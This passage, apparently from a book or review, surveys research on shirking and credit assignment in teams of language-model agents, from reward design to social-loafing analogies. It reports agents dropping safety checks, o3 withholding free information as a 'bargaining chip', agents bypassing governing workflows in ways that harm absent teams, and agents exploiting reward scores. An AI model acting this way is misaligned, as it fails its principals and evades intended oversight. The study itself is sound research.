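Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the pattern that determined which option was unsafe. When the unsafe option was equally likely to have any rank, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%. When the unsafe option always had the lowest value, the rate fell to zero, and the agents still took the second-highest option even though the highest was safe. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two versions, so the new games were not too hard for it.

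Before the pattern changed, Opus also reached 100% success with each of its three optimised prompts, so a principal who looked only at team success could not have told them apart. One prompt told the agents to query every time, and they still succeeded in every game after the change. With the other two, the agents had almost stopped querying, and they failed exactly as Muse's had.

A query adds nothing for an agent that already knows the answer, so skipping the queries was not really shirking. But a check that looks redundant in the training cases may be the only protection in a new one. The Fermat team's reviewer took a similar risk on a smaller scale by arguing that a lemma was true without computing the case.

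### Rewarding the check itself

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, rewards a query for the difference it makes. It prepares four versions of each training game that look identical to the agents until they query. For each agent, either of the two most valuable options may be the unsafe one, and the four versions cover every combination, so no fixed rule based on the visible values can be right in all of them.

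CREDIT then replays each game with the query and without it. A query's net value is the team's average score with the query minus the best score the team could have had if the agent had done its local work instead. An agent earns credit only if it queries in all four versions and the query's net value is positive in each. The credit equals the smallest of the four net values.

This test is very strict because one lucky guess in the four versions is enough to eliminate the credit. If both agents query and use the warnings correctly, the average score is 0.55. If one does local work instead, the score is 0.20 when its uninformed partner chooses wrongly but 0.775 when the partner guesses right. All three prompts that CREDIT produced for Opus scored zero on this test in validation.

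The method combines this credit with training in stages. The agents first learn to query, then to write accurate warnings, then to use them, and finally to do all three together. The first stage compares the worst outcome with a query (0.55) to the worst outcome without one (0.20), so it favors querying.

With CREDIT, both Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in every test game, whichever pattern the hazards followed. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B, for example, succeeded in 42.2% of standard games, compared with 2.9% after ordinary prompt optimisation. It often failed to use the warnings it received.

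The drawback of this reliability is that agents keep buying information they don't need. When the unsafe option was always the least valuable one, none of Opus's queries improved the result, because the option that looked best was already the right one. CREDIT also requires a developer who can change the hidden facts of a task and run it again, which is easy in a game but much harder when the agents are writing a legal memo.

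### Tokens for a common pot

Economists usually study free-riding in the laboratory with a *public goods game*, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. Grosse and colleagues' experiment with students used this kind of game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play the game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven agents shared one pot, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

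In each round, the agents also chose between two groups. In one group, members received 20 extra tokens that they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token as a reward or took three away as a punishment.

The experimenters defined free-riding as contributing five tokens or fewer. The four models without special training in step-by-step reasoning never did this. The best of them, Llama-3.3-70B, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in the original experiment. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini free-rode in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview in 51%. One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

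The title's claim that reasoning corrupts is too strong for this evidence. o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30% of the time at high. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the experiment took place in early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

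The prompt explained the payoffs but gave the agents no goal, and it told them that they were in a "public goods game". A model trained on economics textbooks would have learned that the standard answer is to contribute nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested Llama and o1-mini on a version told as a story and found largely the same behaviour. The name of the game is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but neither version told the agents whose interest to serve.

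Agents also differed from people in how they enforced cooperation. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model used reward more than punishment. Three of the four cooperative models hardly punished, but GPT-4o-mini used about one punishment for every two rewards.

### A reward designed to remove free-riding

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a version of the public goods game for training teams of language models. The agents work in a fixed order, and each sees either the previous agent's output or all the earlier ones. Agent i's reward is

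Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + γcᵢ²/B + (ρ/n)C − P (if C < B).

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of the tokens agent i used, cᵢ is a score for its own contribution, and C is the score of the final output, which the last agent produces. B is the score the team needs to succeed. The constants γ and ρ set the size of the individual and team rewards, and P is the penalty every agent receives if the team fails.

Liang and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, the game has only one equilibrium of the kind they consider, in which every agent contributes and the team succeeds. One condition is that ρ/n must exceed what an agent gives up to raise its quality slightly, even when it is already doing its best. The designer can meet this condition by increasing ρ as the team grows, because a training reward is not money that the agents have to divide.

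The design also avoids Holmström's problem by scoring each agent's contribution separately, which his theorem assumes is impossible. The proof assumes that a language model's contribution never falls below some positive minimum, which already guarantees that every agent contributes something. The more substantial result is that the team reaches its target.

In the experiments, teams trained this way did better than single models and other team methods at programming, mathematics, general knowledge and summarising. These results are good evidence for the training method but weak evidence about free-riding, since a team can improve for many reasons. The reward also penalises each agent for the tokens it uses, so the designers partly created the incentive to save effort that they had to overcome.

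### Withholding help that is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents still fail one another when helping requires no sacrifice. It placed ten copies of a model in an imaginary company. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send pieces without penalty, and senders kept their own copies. Every agent had instructions in its prompt to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

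A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, and OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, but the more capable o3 completed only 17%. The o3 agents answered about 60% of the requests they received. If a task needs four pieces and each arrives independently with a probability of 0.6, all four arrive only 13% of the time, so work can nearly stop when every agent is moderately unhelpful.

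Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to test whether o3 was unwilling or unable to cooperate. When the software answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. It wrote explicitly about withholding or bargaining in its private notes 39% of the time. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game had no trading.

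The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. With automatic requests, its output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum, although the change was meant only to save it work. It normally answered 95% of requests, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

Three small changes to the set-up raised o3's output. Hiding the other agents' revenues and some other information raised it by 22%, which suggests that seeing those revenues had encouraged some rivalry. Spelling out the steps (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised it by 83%. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, raised it by 191%, though output was still only about half the maximum. Sonnet did slightly worse with the bonus, but the difference could be due to chance.

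Moral hazard can't explain o3's behaviour, because the agents saved nothing by withholding information. At most, they were indifferent between sharing and withholding, so the instructions should have led them to share. A more plausible explanation is that o3 treated a cooperative task as a negotiation, perhaps because people often write about exchanges of information as negotiations.

Agents can also be too helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports that agents with separate objectives and no incentive to cooperate frequently did each other favours that bypassed the workflow meant to govern them. Some of these favours harmed teams that were not present. Agents' willingness to help depended on how scarce their resources were, so some of them do consider what they give up by helping, but they are clearly not indifferent to others by default.

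### Interests that exist only in the prompt

In Malenfant's game and in the public goods game, the experimenters gave the models a private cost of effort. A subagent that checks a contract for an orchestrator isn't told that a careful check will cost it 0.45. The results therefore show how models act on a private interest described to them, but not that they have such an interest in ordinary work. Sol's perfect record of not querying at a loss is what one would expect from an obedient model with no interests of its own.

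The experiment with free help comes closer to ordinary work, because the prompt stated only a common goal. Agents failed to cooperate even though they gave up nothing by helping, and the extent of the failure varied widely between models. It is therefore hard to predict from the theory which models will fail to help their teammates, and a principal would do better to test the particular model.

The games are more directly relevant to a principal whose prompts resemble the prompts in the games. An orchestrator creates similar private incentives when it tells each subagent to finish its own part, use as few tokens as possible and expect a score for that part alone. Some models will follow such incentives almost exactly, even when this harms the team.

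The same principal can just as easily describe better incentives, and these need not involve real money. The $1,000 bonus that nearly tripled o3's output was imaginary. The principal could, for example, tell every agent that the whole team's result is its own. Yadav and colleagues' experiment suggests that a general instruction like this may not be enough, and that explicit steps or a small reward for helping can work better.

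## Why do agents trained on a shared reward sometimes stop contributing?

Holmström's theorem depends on budget balance. A developer who trains a team of AI agents can ignore that constraint, because a training reward isn't money that the agents have to divide. If ten agents together produce 10 units, each can receive a score of 10. A reward that gives every agent the whole team's score is called a *common reward*.

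In the running example, an agent rewarded with the team's whole output minus its own cost of effort works at the efficient level of 1, whatever the team's size. Ten such agents produce 10 units of output, and each is credited with all 10, for a total of 100 before effort costs. A partnership would need ten times its income to pay its members this way.

### Rewards as success indicators

In Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's theory of teams, the members know different things but share one goal. The theory deals with what each member should observe, tell the others and decide. It has no incentive problem, because the members' interests don't conflict.

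Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asked how the head of an organisation could get self-interested employees to behave like such a team. The head could pay each employee only for making the right decision, but would then have to know what everyone did and what they should have done. Profit sharing requires much less information. Employee i receives

αᵢ × (the organisation's payoff) + Aᵢ,

where the share αᵢ is positive and Aᵢ is any constant. Groves adds in a footnote that this pay can be a "success indicator" instead of money, so the payments need not add up to any particular fraction of the payoff. A training reward fits that description.

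Any positive share works in Groves's model because employees care only about their pay and lose nothing by deciding well. The size of the share matters once effort lowers an agent's own payoff, as in the running example, where an agent's effort equals its share. A developer who penalises agents for the tokens they use should therefore subtract the penalty from a reward based on the whole team's output, not a tenth of it.

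### Why the reward matters even for copies

The choice of reward matters even when the agents are copies running on the same weights, because of how training usually updates those weights.

Suppose the weights determine a single number e, the effort of every copy, and that each copy's effort varies slightly at random. After each attempt, the training software checks whether a copy that worked harder than usual received a higher reward, and adjusts e accordingly. If copy i's reward is its own share of output minus its own cost, an extra unit of its effort changes that reward by

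1/n − eᵢ.

All n copies adjust the same e, so their adjustments add up to n(1/n − e), or 1 − ne. Effort stops changing when this total reaches zero, at e = 1/n. If each copy's reward is instead the team's total surplus, an extra unit of effort by copy i changes that reward by 1 − eᵢ. The adjustments then add up to n(1 − e), and effort settles at 1.

If ten copies currently work at 0.5 and one happens to work at 0.6, output rises by 0.1 and that copy's effort cost rises by 0.055. Its share of the output rises by only 0.01, so its reward falls by 0.045 and training lowers everyone's effort. Training on the team's surplus would instead raise everyone's effort, because the surplus rises by 0.045.

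The first method ignores the 0.09 that the other nine copies gained. If the software worked out what would happen when all ten changed their effort together, each copy's own share would be enough, because its reward would then be e − e²/2, which is highest at 1. But the usual update treats each copy as if the others would stay as they are. Sharing weights therefore doesn't prevent training from producing the same low effort as a partnership of ten strangers. (Whether finished copies choose alike when they run is a separate question.)

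### When the reward has to be split

Budget balance is a real constraint when the agents belong to different owners who split one fee. Suppose ten firms each supply one agent to a project and receive a tenth of the client's fee. Each firm pays the full cost of its own agent's computing but gets only a tenth of the fee, so it will train or instruct the agent to work at an effort level of 0.1. The client can't promise every firm the whole fee without paying it ten times. Holmström's theorem therefore applies to the firms, even if their agents have no interests of their own.

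Some developers split the reward among agents when they don't have to. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses teams in which several agents each propose an answer and a router picks one to use. Under a winner-take-all rule, only the agent whose answer is picked receives the reward, so the agents' shares add up to one.

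Under winner-take-all, only the agent whose answer the router picks can earn the reward. Suppose two agents are both right and the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time. The team would still be right without agent 1, so agent 1 contributes nothing, but it receives an average reward of 0.8 that would otherwise go to agent 2. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that winner-take-all trains each agent to raise its own expected reward instead of the team's, and that the resulting error equals the agent's effect on its competitors' reward. The error disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers. In eight small simulated teams, winner-take-all always ended up performing worse than common reward.

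Splitting credit too narrowly can also stop agents from helping one another. In a cooking-game experiment in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), one agent supplied items and the other placed them. When only the agent that placed an item received credit, cooperation ended and the team's result fell by about 65, to 0.4. According to the paper, this way of splitting credit makes no difference to a learner that optimises a single team reward.

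### The noise in a common reward

A shared reward gives agents the right incentive but little information about what they did well. Suppose ten agents each attempt a separate problem with a 50% chance of success, and each receives a reward equal to the number of problems the team solved. The variance of that reward is 2.5, of which an agent's own result accounts for 0.25 and its teammates' results account for the other nine-tenths. Detecting an agent's own effect therefore takes roughly ten times as many attempts as it would with individual scores. Working out how much each agent or step contributed is called the *credit-assignment problem*.

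Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called one result of this problem the "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of simple agents on maze tasks for a joint reward. When one central learner controlled both agents, it could end up using only one.

"Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" illustrates how this happens with a football team whose reward is the number of goals. Suppose one player scores with half her shots and the other with a tenth. Whenever the weaker player shoots instead of her teammate, the team's expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Training therefore teaches her to stop shooting before she gets the practice that might have made her as good. She differs from a free-rider because she saves no effort by holding back, and a missed chance lowers her own reward by the full amount.

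Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to learn a separate value for each agent. They approximated the team's expected future reward Q by a sum,

Q ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_d(h_d, a_d),

where hᵢ is what agent i has observed and aᵢ is its action. Training adjusts the parts until their total predicts the team's reward. In a game where agents fetched objects, the two parts came to match the points that each agent had earned, although the game never reported them separately.

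On the hardest map, which had a single corridor, this method still left a lazy agent unless the two agents shared weights, which lets each use what the other has learned. Weight sharing caused problems in another game, where the same object was worth ten times as much when one particular agent collected it. The method also assumes that a sum is a good approximation, which it isn't when two workers lift one crate together.

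### Three measures of contribution

Other remedies compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A *difference reward* gives agent i the team's score G minus the score without that agent:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ.

Groves had used a similar idea for a company whose divisions report to a head office. A manager who receives only his own division's profit may lie in his report to get more resources. Groves's rule pays him that profit plus the profit the head office expects the other divisions to make, based on all the reports, minus a constant. A lie that costs the other divisions more than it gains his own therefore reduces his pay.

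A *counterfactual baseline*, which Foerster and colleagues popularised in 2018, keeps agent i in the team but replaces its action with its average behaviour:

Cᵢ = G − E[G | what the other agents did].

Here E is the average over the actions agent i might have taken under its current weights. The agent gets a positive score if its action did better than this average, given what its teammates did.

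Both methods subtract from the reward a quantity that agent i's action can't affect. This lowers the reward equally for all of the agent's possible actions, so training still favours the same ones. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the average update is the same as under common reward, so such methods can help only by reducing noise.

*Shapley credit* averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, write it as

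φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where N is the size of the team, S is any group that excludes agent i, and v(S) is the score that S would earn alone. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S come before agent i in a random order.

The table shows these measures for two loaders with inputs of 3 and 4. Their output is 3 + 4 = 7 if they carry separate sacks and 3 × 4 = 12 if they lift crates together. For the counterfactual baseline, we assume their inputs average 2.5 and 3.5.

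| Reward | Sacks: rewards | Sacks: first loader's gain from one more unit of input | Crates: rewards | Crates: first loader's gain from one more unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reward | 7 and 7 | 1 | 12 and 12 | 4 |
| Equal split | 3.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 | 6 and 6 | 2 |
| Difference reward | 3 and 4 | 1 | 12 and 12 | 4 |
| Counterfactual baseline | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 2 and 1.5 | 4 |
| Shapley credit | 3 and 4 | 1 | 6 and 6 | 2 |

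One more unit of effort from the first loader adds 1 to output with sacks and 4 with crates. Common reward, difference rewards and counterfactual baselines all give him that full amount. Shapley credit always adds up to the team's score, and for the crates it is the same as an equal split. If effort carries a private penalty, Shapley credit therefore brings back free-riding where the work is hardest to divide. Ben-Gal and Tong show that a version of Shapley credit avoids this by replacing absent agents with their average behaviour instead of deleting them.

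Shapley credit also takes a lot of computation, since a team of ten has 1,024 possible subgroups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) still applies a version of it to teams of language models. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses a version within a single model that proposes several candidate answers and receives one score for the set. This prevents wrong candidates from earning a positive reward just because another candidate is right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys other methods, including one in which a language model reads the agents' conversation and judges what each contributed. This method brings back a monitor, and somebody has to check its judgements.

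Ben-Gal and Tong tested whether less noise improves training. Their agents used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to solve school mathematics problems. In each team of nine, three copies with the same role started from the same weights and saw the same problems and team results. One copy learned from common reward, one from winner-take-all reward and one from an estimate of its own contribution. The router picked answers at random, so all three methods were right on average and differed only in noise.

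Before training, the common reward produced about 2.4 times as much noise as the contribution estimate in teams of three and about 11 times as much in teams of nine. In the nine-agent teams, the copy that learned from its own contribution beat the common-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons. With larger training steps, 4 of 10 common-reward copies ended more than five percentage points less accurate than before training, while none of the contribution copies did. In teams of three, less noise made no clear difference. An agent can therefore get worse at its job under a common reward even if it has nothing to gain from doing less.

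### A lazy agent in a team of language models

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the lazy agent among five recurring failures in training teams of LLM agents. In another of these failures, an orchestrator gets a bonus for running work in parallel, so it starts subagents that do nothing useful. Those subagents are idle because of the orchestrator's reward, not their own.

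Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied lazy agents in ReMA, a method for training two agents that solve mathematics problems in conversation. A *meta-thinking agent* plans and checks progress, and a *reasoning agent* carries out the steps. Both run on the same weights and differ only in their role prompts. The only reward is for the final answer, and the training applies it to every turn of the conversation.

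After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank message or copied its partner. In one problem, the agents had to find the number of ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent wrote nothing at first and then gave 2,520 as the answer. If it had counted the letters itself, it could have found the right answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

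Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. They quantified the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. A small change means the partner was hardly using the message. This doesn't measure quality, since a misleading message can also have a large influence.

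They compared four set-ups on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Set-up | Correct | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Both agents had substantial influence |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | The reasoning agent had much less than its partner |
| Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% | The gap narrowed |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' remedy | 78.4% | Both agents' influence grew during training |

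The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of three problems and could easily be chance. The change in influence is better evidence of laziness. Under ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero. Across seven sets of problems, the ReMA pair averaged 52.0%, while one agent trained alone averaged 55.1%, so the second agent brought no benefit.

### Why dividing by turns can favour short exchanges

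Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to how ReMA averages its updates. It divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns T in the conversation, so that long conversations don't dominate training. If Z is a turn's contribution before this division, its actual contribution is

g = Z / T.

The theorem compares a short and a long continuation of the same conversation that lead to the same final reward. The short one affects the weights more unless the long one's Z is at least T_long/T_short times the short one's.

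Suppose the agents can reach the right answer in either 2 turns or 4. If Z is 1 in both cases, each turn contributes 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the short conversation twice as strongly at the point where the two diverge. Z would have to be 2 for the long conversation to match it. A blank reply or a copied answer tends to end the conversation sooner, and Zhang and colleagues found that conversations with lazy replies were shorter during the first 20 training steps.

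The theorem doesn't establish that training will favour short conversations overall. Zhang and colleagues write that when both routes fail, "the shorter one is penalized less", but their formula implies the opposite. When Z is −1, the short route contributes −1/2 and the long route contributes −1/4, so training discourages the short one more.

The net effect depends on how the conversation has gone so far. ReMA scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. If half of them succeed, success counts as +1 and failure as −1. If a conversation starts well and has a 75% chance of success by either route, the average contribution is 0.25 for the short route and 0.125 for the long one, so training favours the short one. After a poor start, with a 25% chance of success by either route, the averages are −0.25 and −0.125, so training favours the long one. At 50%, both averages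 are zero.

The experiments give the explanation better support. Zhang and colleagues' full method removes the division by T, and putting it back lowered accuracy on all four sets of problems they tried. Accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.9% on the harder OlympiadBench and from 20% to 13.3% on the AIME 2024 competition, though the AIME drop is only two problems.

Removing the division wasn't enough, so the method also rewards a message for influencing the next one. It measures influence by grouping messages that express nearly the same idea and averaging how much hiding each one changes the probability of the next message. Without this reward, OlympiadBench accuracy fell to 45.3%. A third component lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. This is useful but has little to do with laziness, so the 78.4% is only partly due to making agents less lazy. A simpler remedy, which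 used another model to score each turn, made training collapse after about 30 steps, probably because the agents learned to exploit the scores.

This is mainly a fault in the training objective, not free-riding in the economist's sense. The reasoning agent had no private reason to avoid effort, and a wrong answer lowered its reward as much as its partner's. The developer could remove the preference for short conversations by removing the division by T, but not by changing how the two agents split the reward. The final-answer reward also gives the agents no reason to share the work. Whenever the meta-thinking agent can solve a problem alone, a partner that copies its answer scores as well as one that checks it.

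### Later tests of better credit

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained a similar pair, in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver then gives the answer. Their method gives the Thinker a difference reward, which is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. They compared this method with ReMA's common reward.

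With a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that Zhang and colleagues used, the pair solved 74.4% of MATH500 before training, 75.4% after training with common reward and 77.6% after training with the difference reward. The difference reward also beat common reward on MATH500 by 1 to 1.6 points for the three other models tested this way. Results on other problem sets were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with common reward and 45% with the difference reward. Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference reward used more computing.

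Li and colleagues argue that their method discourages free-riding because a Thinker that makes no difference gets no reward. But a shared reward doesn't systematically encourage such a Thinker either, since the pair's score is the same whatever it writes. By their own theorem, subtracting the Solver's score leaves the average update unchanged. The gains on MATH500 are therefore better evidence that a more precise signal helps than that the Thinker had been shirking. The trained Thinker seems to have contributed something, because accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.0% when they removed it.

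He and colleagues found a common reward that made agents do too much instead of too little. Copies of a 4-billion-parameter model searched a shared collection of documents for pairs of statements that contradict each other. The team's score was F1, which combines *recall* (the share of real contradictions that the team found) with *precision* (the share of reported pairs that were real). After 40 training steps, teams of four copies had these results on new documents:

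| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Each copy's own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Common reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

With common reward, the copies reported more pairs, and most of the pairs they reported were wrong. The score partly rewards this. If a team has reported r pairs, of which h are real, and there are t real contradictions in all, F1 is 2h/(r + t). Reporting one more pair raises the expected score whenever its chance of being real is above h/(r + t), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 10.9%, a pair with a 6% chance of being real is worth reporting.

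He and colleagues say Shapley credit works better because it penalizes the copy that made each wrong claim. Half of any positive credit for a claim also goes to the copies whose messages it cites, so a copy can earn credit by helping another. With eight copies, common reward lowered F1 from 19.5% to 15.8%, while Shapley credit raised it only slightly, to 20.1%. Common reward was training the team to raise F1 itself, so the failure looks more like the result of a noisy signal than of a wrong incentive.

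## Does each AI agent add less as the team grows, and is that shirking?

Psychologists have asked this question about people for more than a century. Members of a larger team can each produce less because they try less hard, or because they get in one another's way while trying as hard as ever. Only the first is shirking, and psychologists needed an experiment to tell the two apart.

### Ropes and cheers

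In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled on a rope. Men pulling alone averaged about 85 kg of force each, men in teams of seven averaged 65 kg, and men in teams of fourteen averaged 61 kg. Ringelmann published the results in 1913 and thought the main reason for the drop was that men in a team don't all pull at the same moment. But he also described prisoners turning the crank of a flour mill, who each relied on their neighbours and sometimes let the crank carry their hands round.

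In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues removed the coordination problem by blindfolding a volunteer at the front of the rope and having assistants behind him only pretend to pull. Volunteers pulled at about 90% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was helping, and at about 85% when they believed two or more were. In real teams of six, force per person had dropped to about 78%. Weaker effort therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the loss in real teams.

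Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins used the same trick in 1979 with people who clapped and shouted as loudly as they could. In the shouting version, the volunteers wore blindfolds and headphones so they couldn't tell whether anyone else was really shouting. The table shows how much sound each person made, as a share of what they made alone.

| Group size | Real group | Pretended group | Left after coordination losses alone |
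|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 82% | 80% |
| 6 | 36% | 74% | 49% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. In a group of six, people shouted at 74% of their solo effort, and poor timing and overlapping sound wasted about half of that effort. Latané and his co-authors called the drop in effort *social loafing*. In 1981, they found that it disappeared when people believed the experimenters could measure each voice separately. The truck's owner achieves the same thing with a scale at the foot of the ramp.

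Steven Karau and Williams combined 78 studies of loafing in 1993. On average, people working collectively put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort than people working alone, a moderate difference. They loafed less when others could evaluate their individual work, when the task or the group mattered to them, and when they expected their colleagues to do badly. Most of this fits the economists' model, although the participants weren't splitting a fee. Shouting is tiring, and a volunteer gains little from shouting louder when no one can pick out their voice.

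The *bystander effect* is a related finding about emergencies. In 1968, John Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom with recordings that they took for other students. One of the recorded speakers then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

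The usual explanation for the bystander effect is that each bystander feels less responsible when others could act. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) points out that this can't explain every case, since some bystanders later say they hadn't expected anyone else to step in. Bystanders may also hold back because they fear embarrassment or see others doing nothing.

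Even if each person is less willing to help, the victim may be no worse off. If five bystanders each acted independently with a probability of 31%, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as with a single bystander. How much each member adds is a separate measurement from how well the team does, and studies of AI teams often report only team performance.

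### Thirty agents with one answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, borrow Ringelmann's name for a law about how much information a team of AI agents supplies. If N agents tend to give the same answers, a principal who asks all of them learns less than he would from N independent ones. The *effective team size* is the number of independent agents that would be as informative:

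N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ = c/N^β.

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The constant c sets how strong the correlation is, and β sets how quickly it weakens as the team grows. If β is zero, the correlation never weakens, so the effective size can't rise above 1/c however many agents the principal adds.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agents answered each question alone, then saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 and β was zero. Thirty agents were therefore worth

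30 / (1 + 29 × 0.85) = 30 / 25.65 ≈ 1.2

independent ones. The table applies the formula to teams of 30 with the values that Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and GSM-Hard contains arithmetic word problems that agents answer with a number. The mixed teams combine Qwen with models from two other developers, Llama and Ministral.

| Questions | Copies before any contact | Copies after debate | Mixed team after debate |
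|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPQA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| GSM-Hard | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Loafing can't easily explain the first column, because these agents had seen nothing from a teammate to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions they were already almost completely redundant, since each copy did the work and reached the same answer as the others. The next section covers the shared training behind this. Mixing model families raised the ceiling on all three sets of questions, because different models make different mistakes.

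On GSM-Hard, contact itself reduced the effective size from 4.7 to 1.8. Bertalanič and Fortuna explain this with a simple model of conformity. Suppose that an agent in the minority adopts the most common answer with probability α each time it sees a peer who gave that answer. If each agent sees k peers in each of τ rounds, the share of the original disagreement that survives is about

(1 − α)^(kτ).

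With α at 0.1, six such encounters leave about 53% of the disagreement, whether an agent sees one peer in each of six rounds or two peers in each of three. In the experiment, teams of ten with these two schedules ended up with similar agreement, between 0.56 and 0.61. The agents were deferring to one another, which is different from doing less work.

Two control conditions support that reading. In one, agents saw only their own earlier answer before revising it, and in the other they saw answers to unrelated problems. Accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% whether or not the agents debated. The improvement came from trying the problem again, so the agents were still doing useful work when they revised, but seeing their colleagues' answers didn't improve accuracy further.

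A team of accurate agents can have a small effective size, so effective size is not a measure of quality. Ten flawless experts would count as one because they would all give the same correct answer. This is partly why a stronger version of Qwen, which solved 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions on its own, had a c of 1.00. A second measure, based on whether agents are right and wrong on the same questions, avoids this problem, and it also levelled off as teams grew. For a principal, the most practical result may be that tests with two, three and five agents predicted the effective size of Qwen teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5%.

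### Agreeing with a wrong majority

The experiment in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) is closer to Ingham's method because the teammates were imaginary. A model had to find an identification number by following three linked facts through a page of system logs. The prompt also contained a wrong number as a preliminary guess. In most conditions, the model read that one or more named AI auditors would check its work and correct any errors. When there were at least two auditors, the model also read that they had already agreed unanimously on the wrong number.

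Shehata and Li placed this puzzle in background text from three existing test sets: SWE-bench (software problems), GAIA (research questions) and Multi-Challenge (long conversations). The table shows how often the models found the right number instead of settling on the wrong one.

| Model and background text | No auditors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
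| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 75% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

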